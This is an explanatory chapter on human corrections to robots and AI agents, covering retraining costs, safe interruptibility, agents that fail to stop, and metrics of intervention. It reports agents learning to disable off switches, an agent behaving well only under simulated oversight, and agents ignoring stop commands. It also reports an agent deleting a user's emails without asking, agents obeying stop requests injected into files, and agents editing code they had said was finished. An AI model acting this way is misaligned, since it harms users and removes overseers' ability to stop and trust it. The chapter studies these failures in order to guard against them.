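| Session and computing | 108 |
| Session, computing and checks on old skills | 308 |
| The same, but training prevents only 80% of recurrences | 385 |
| The same, with the cost shared among five faults | 77 for each fault |

A household robot that makes the mistake once a day would take more than a year to make it 385 times. Twenty warehouse robots that each make it three times a day would reach that number in a week. Fixing several faults in one training session lowers the threshold for each, which is a good reason to save corrections and train on them together.

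Checks on old skills take the most work in this example, and 200 attempts is a modest number. Sheng and colleagues recommend a few hundred paired attempts, with and without the change, before a robot applies any automatic correction. Huang and colleagues show why an average over many tasks is not enough. Of 18 tasks left out of training, their correcting network improved 12, made five worse and left one unchanged. They ran 100 attempts per task in simulation. The same check on a real robot would take 30 hours at a minute per attempt.

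Training a FlowCorrect module takes about half an hour on one processor, which at the same price costs as much as three minutes of the instructor's time. This cheaper training would lower the third estimate only from 308 to 263. Supervising the session may also add no cost if the robot is doing useful work that someone would have watched anyway. In either case, the checks are still needed unless engineers can show that the change affects only a few situations.

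The calculation assumes that someone has to repeat the correction every time the fault recurs. A stored rule that takes one minute to explain can make this repetition unnecessary, and then no number of recurrences would justify an hour of training. If the rule works only some of the time, only the remaining failures count towards n. So if a robot can follow written rules, it is worth trying one first and keeping the recording of the fault for a later training session.

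Counting each recurrence as one lost minute also understates the damage some faults do. If the arm knocks over a full cup beside a laptop, one recurrence could cost more than the training, computing and checks combined. Until a new policy has passed those checks, the instructor still needs a way to stop the arm or block the movement.

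## How can correction make behaviour worse?

Retesting old skills can reveal that a correction makes attempts fail that used to succeed, as with the mug and the microwave, or that retraining has erased a skill. It is less likely to reveal that a policy has learned to repeat a mistake, that a robot avoids its supervisor, or that an agent carries on after someone tells it to stop.

### Learning the mistake with the recovery

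Suppose the arm closes its gripper two centimetres short of the cup, and the instructor then opens the gripper, moves it forward and lifts the cup. Because the attempt succeeds, an engineer might train on all of it. Behaviour cloning raises the probability of every recorded action, including the early closing, so the policy may learn to miss the cup before grasping it.

Shi and colleagues faced this problem in the original demonstrations for *Yell At Your Robot*, because the operators steering the robot arms made mistakes too. Finding such mistakes usually means searching the recordings by hand. These operators instead pressed one foot pedal when they named a new skill and another when they named a correction. Software could then remove the segment just before each correction, where something had probably gone wrong, and keep the recovery.

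The researchers tested the filter by training a simpler policy, without separate high and low levels, on the filtered data and then on all the data. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts.

| Task and stage | Filtered data | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Bag packing, one item | 5 | 2 |
| Bag packing, two items | 0 | 1 |
| Bag packing, three items | 0 | 0 |
| Trail mix, one ingredient | 12 | 11 |
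| Trail mix, two ingredients | 4 | 4 |
| Trail mix, three ingredients | 1 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the larger, mixed dataset made the policy worse. The counts support this only weakly, since the biggest difference is three attempts and the policy did better with the mixed dataset at one stage. They also saw less stable training and occasional poor movements in familiar situations, which fits their explanation. OLAF provides stronger evidence because success rose clearly when it replaced the faulty actions, although the replacements also showed the robot what to do instead.

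Removing a whole segment also discards any good movement before the mistake. A value function such as RECAP's can label individual actions as bad, but this works only if its estimates are accurate.

### Learning to avoid interruption

A robot that learns from rewards can learn the wrong behaviour from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot outside and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Bringing in boxes therefore yields only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside and sort. Because being stopped reduces its reward, a robot might also learn to disable its stop button.

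Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn whatever behaviour would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They call this property safe interruptibility. Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings:

π_int(a | s) = θ I(s) π_stop(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) is 1 when something calls for an interruption in situation s and 0 otherwise. The call takes effect with probability θ, and when it does, the robot follows π_stop instead of its own policy π. HG-DAgger's formula for shared control has the same form, with the human driver in place of π_stop.

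What the robot learns then depends on how it updates its value estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the best available next action
- **Sarsa:** r + γ Q(s′, a′), which uses the next action that the robot actually takes

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. Outside, carrying a box has an estimated value of 1 and shutting down has a value of 0. The table shows the target for the action "go outside".

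| Algorithm | Robot carries a box | Person shuts it down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sarsa | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Sarsa | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If sorting has a value of 0.6, the robot goes outside under Q-learning but stays in under Sarsa. Safe-Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, calculates the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if a person has just forced a different action.

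Q-learning is indifferent to shutdown only if the system records the shutdown as the robot's action. If the system instead records that the robot chose "carry" and ended up switched off, Q-learning will also learn that carrying often brings no reward.

The proofs for both algorithms also require conditions that real robots rarely meet. The robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, so it can't break anything permanently, and it must keep trying every action in every situation. The reward must also be correct from the start.

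Interruptions even have to fail some of the time, because a robot that people always stop at the door never learns what to do outside. One permitted schedule sets θ, the probability that a stop signal works, to 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7 per cent of stop signals would fail after a million steps, a rate few people would accept on a machine that could injure someone. A smaller c makes the stop signal more reliable but lets the robot explore less.

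In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested how four algorithms respond to interruptions. In one simulated grid, a supervisor could stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa modified in the same way as Safe-Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward, learned to disable it.

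In another test, the task had a flaw that agents could exploit for extra reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and stopped the real run if the agent exploited the flaw in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit the flaw in the real run. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

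However, ignoring interruptions can also make an agent behave worse. In a third test, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, which then made many of its actions random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they also ignored this change to their actions.

Safe interruptibility depends on keeping interruptions out of the reward, so it doesn't extend to a method such as RLIF, where interventions determine the reward and each one counts as a penalty. Even Q-learning would learn to avoid interventions if trained this way. The robot might avoid them by working better, but it could also learn to make mistakes that the supervisor doesn't notice.

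HIL-SERL is closer to Safe-Sarsa. Its reward comes from completing the task, and its critic is trained as if the robot's own actor will choose the next action. However, the proofs don't cover HIL-SERL's neural networks. Behaviour cloning has no reward, so it gives the robot no incentive to avoid takeovers.

### Failing to stop

Software agents can keep going after someone tells them to stop. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to ask first. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks, and that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

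According to the database entry, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. That explains why the agent didn't ask first, but not why her repeated stop commands failed. They may have waited in a queue, as messages do in some tools, or reached the model without changing its behaviour.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ignore a stop request. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each one at some point, inserted a stop request and noted how the model responded. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six different requests and ten positions per task, or 63,000 trials in total. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the team had cancelled the task. The agent could check a digital signature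 to confirm that a request came from its trusted operator.

Overall, agents failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of test tasks, and in 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a set of recordings of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent throughout. On the two standard sets, most agents that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that detects only refusals would miss them.

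Theorists have long argued that avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so capable agents may resist it. Some responses fit this idea. In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the dataset, the agent put the task first. But other explanations also have support:

- **Doubt about the sender:** On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 per cent of failures described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few of these responses used the signature check.
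- **Misreading:** After a request to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".
- **Choosing the wrong action:** In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing the shutdown.

About half of the SWE-bench failures came with no stated reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, because 61 per cent of the SWE-chat failures came after the signature check had confirmed the request.

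Each trial covers the response to a single request, so the rates don't show whether repeating "stop" would have worked. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never asking it to stop and still get a perfect score. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that a system can also manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it.

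Wording an instruction more strongly can't guarantee that the model will stop, because the model still weighs the instruction against everything else. *The Law of Stop* instead puts the stop in the program around the model. That program can revoke a password or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes.

Even this kind of stop needs careful engineering. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires it to prevent new tool calls and model requests, withdraw open requests for approval, and stop any helper agents. The developers tested all of these, but one of their stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs and they couldn't find out why. They also describe a fault in which, when a stop closes an approval request, the model receives "denied, do not retry". The agent might then avoid that step when it resumes, even though the user only wanted to pause the work.

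### Wrong, conflicting and unauthorised corrections

A machine that follows every correction will also follow bad ones. In the *Q-OIL* study, many human corrections were no better than the robot's own actions. In the RLIF simulations, copying a weak expert was worse than having no corrections.

RECAP and TIDE are both vulnerable to this problem because neither checks the quality of a takeover. Gu and colleagues discard failed attempts, but this still keeps clumsy takeovers that end in success. HIL-SERL's approach is safer because it judges each correction by its results.

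Coding agents can follow a request even when they recognise that it is needless. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested agents with repeated requests to improve code that they had already said needed no more changes. On algorithm problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 36.0 per cent of the turns in which it said no edit was needed, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 24.3 per cent. On Java homework, the rate for Opus was 71.7 per cent, more than twice that of the next-highest model. When an agent says the code is finished and then changes it anyway, the user has little reason to check for new errors.

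If a speech recogniser transcribes "right" as "left", a system like *Yell At Your Robot* moves the arm the wrong way and may save the wrong word with the camera images from that moment as training data. The instructor will probably notice the movement and correct it, but the false record remains unless someone removes it. Showing the transcript on a screen would let the instructor spot the error and delete the record at once.

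Instructors can also disagree when neither is wrong. Suppose one person steers the gripper five centimetres to the left of an obstacle and another steers it five centimetres to the right. A policy trained to minimise the squared difference from both will learn the average, which goes straight into the obstacle. Policies that turn random noise into a movement can represent both routes, but they may still produce the one the current user dislikes.

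Commands can also reflect different users' preferences. Shi and colleagues note that "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" can both be reasonable near a food container, so their high-level policy uses earlier images to choose between them. Those images may show what the robot was doing, but not which user prefers which command. Recording who gave each correction would let engineers separate users' preferences.

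Some commands come from people who have no right to give them. Biyani and colleagues tested how agents respond to such commands by hiding 32 stop requests per model in files and database results that the agents read while working. The correct response was to keep working. The table compares the results with those for genuine stop requests on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored genuine request, with signature check | Ignored genuine request, no check | Obeyed hidden request, no check |
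|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check the sender, those that were hardest to fool also tended to ignore their real operator most often, although DeepSeek did fairly well on both tests. Adding a signature check made genuine requests more effective for every model except DeepSeek, and Fable 5 went from ignoring 23 per cent of them to ignoring none. The check came with instructions about a trusted operator and a reminder in each request, so the signature may not account for the whole improvement.

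A robot that takes spoken commands has the same weakness, because anyone within range of the microphone can speak to it. One solution is to let anyone stop the robot but allow only known instructors to redirect it or add to its training data. A needless stop usually does little harm when a robot arm is holding a cup, but it could be dangerous for a car on a motorway. Orseau and Armstrong don't intend for just anyone to be able to interrupt their agent, and they suggest a digitally signed message as one way to trigger a stop.

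### When fewer interventions mislead

The share of time under human control often falls as training continues, but this doesn't prove that the robot has improved. The share also falls if the instructor gets tired, becomes more tolerant or trusts the robot too much. The table shows an invented example with 100 attempts in each column. It assumes that every fault ruins the attempt unless the instructor notices it and takes over.

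| | At first | Robot improves | Instructor pays less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a fault | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Takeovers | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Failures that nobody stops | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Successes if nobody takes over | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The number of takeovers halves in both cases, but only one robot has improved. The last row shows which one, because it gives the result of a test without takeovers, where the instructor's attention can't affect the result.

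To test TIDE, Gu and colleagues judge each policy by 20 attempts without takeovers. They use the share of human-controlled steps only to measure how much supervision a task needs. Every policy starts from the same set of positions, so easier starting positions can't explain a better score. If someone has to stop the robot for safety, it gets credit only for the stages it has already completed, so an observer can prevent damage without improving the score.

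A test of twenty attempts can detect only large changes. In the example, the robot that hasn't improved would succeed about 12 times and the one that has would succeed about 16 times, but chance could easily shift either count by two or more. Tests without takeovers are especially important for RLIF, because it trains the robot to reduce interventions.

A test without takeovers measures only how well the robot works alone. If a person will continue to supervise it, engineers also need to know how many failures that person misses. They can count these by checking recordings of supervised work for failures that nobody stopped. In the example, the number rises from 4 to 22 when the instructor pays less attention.
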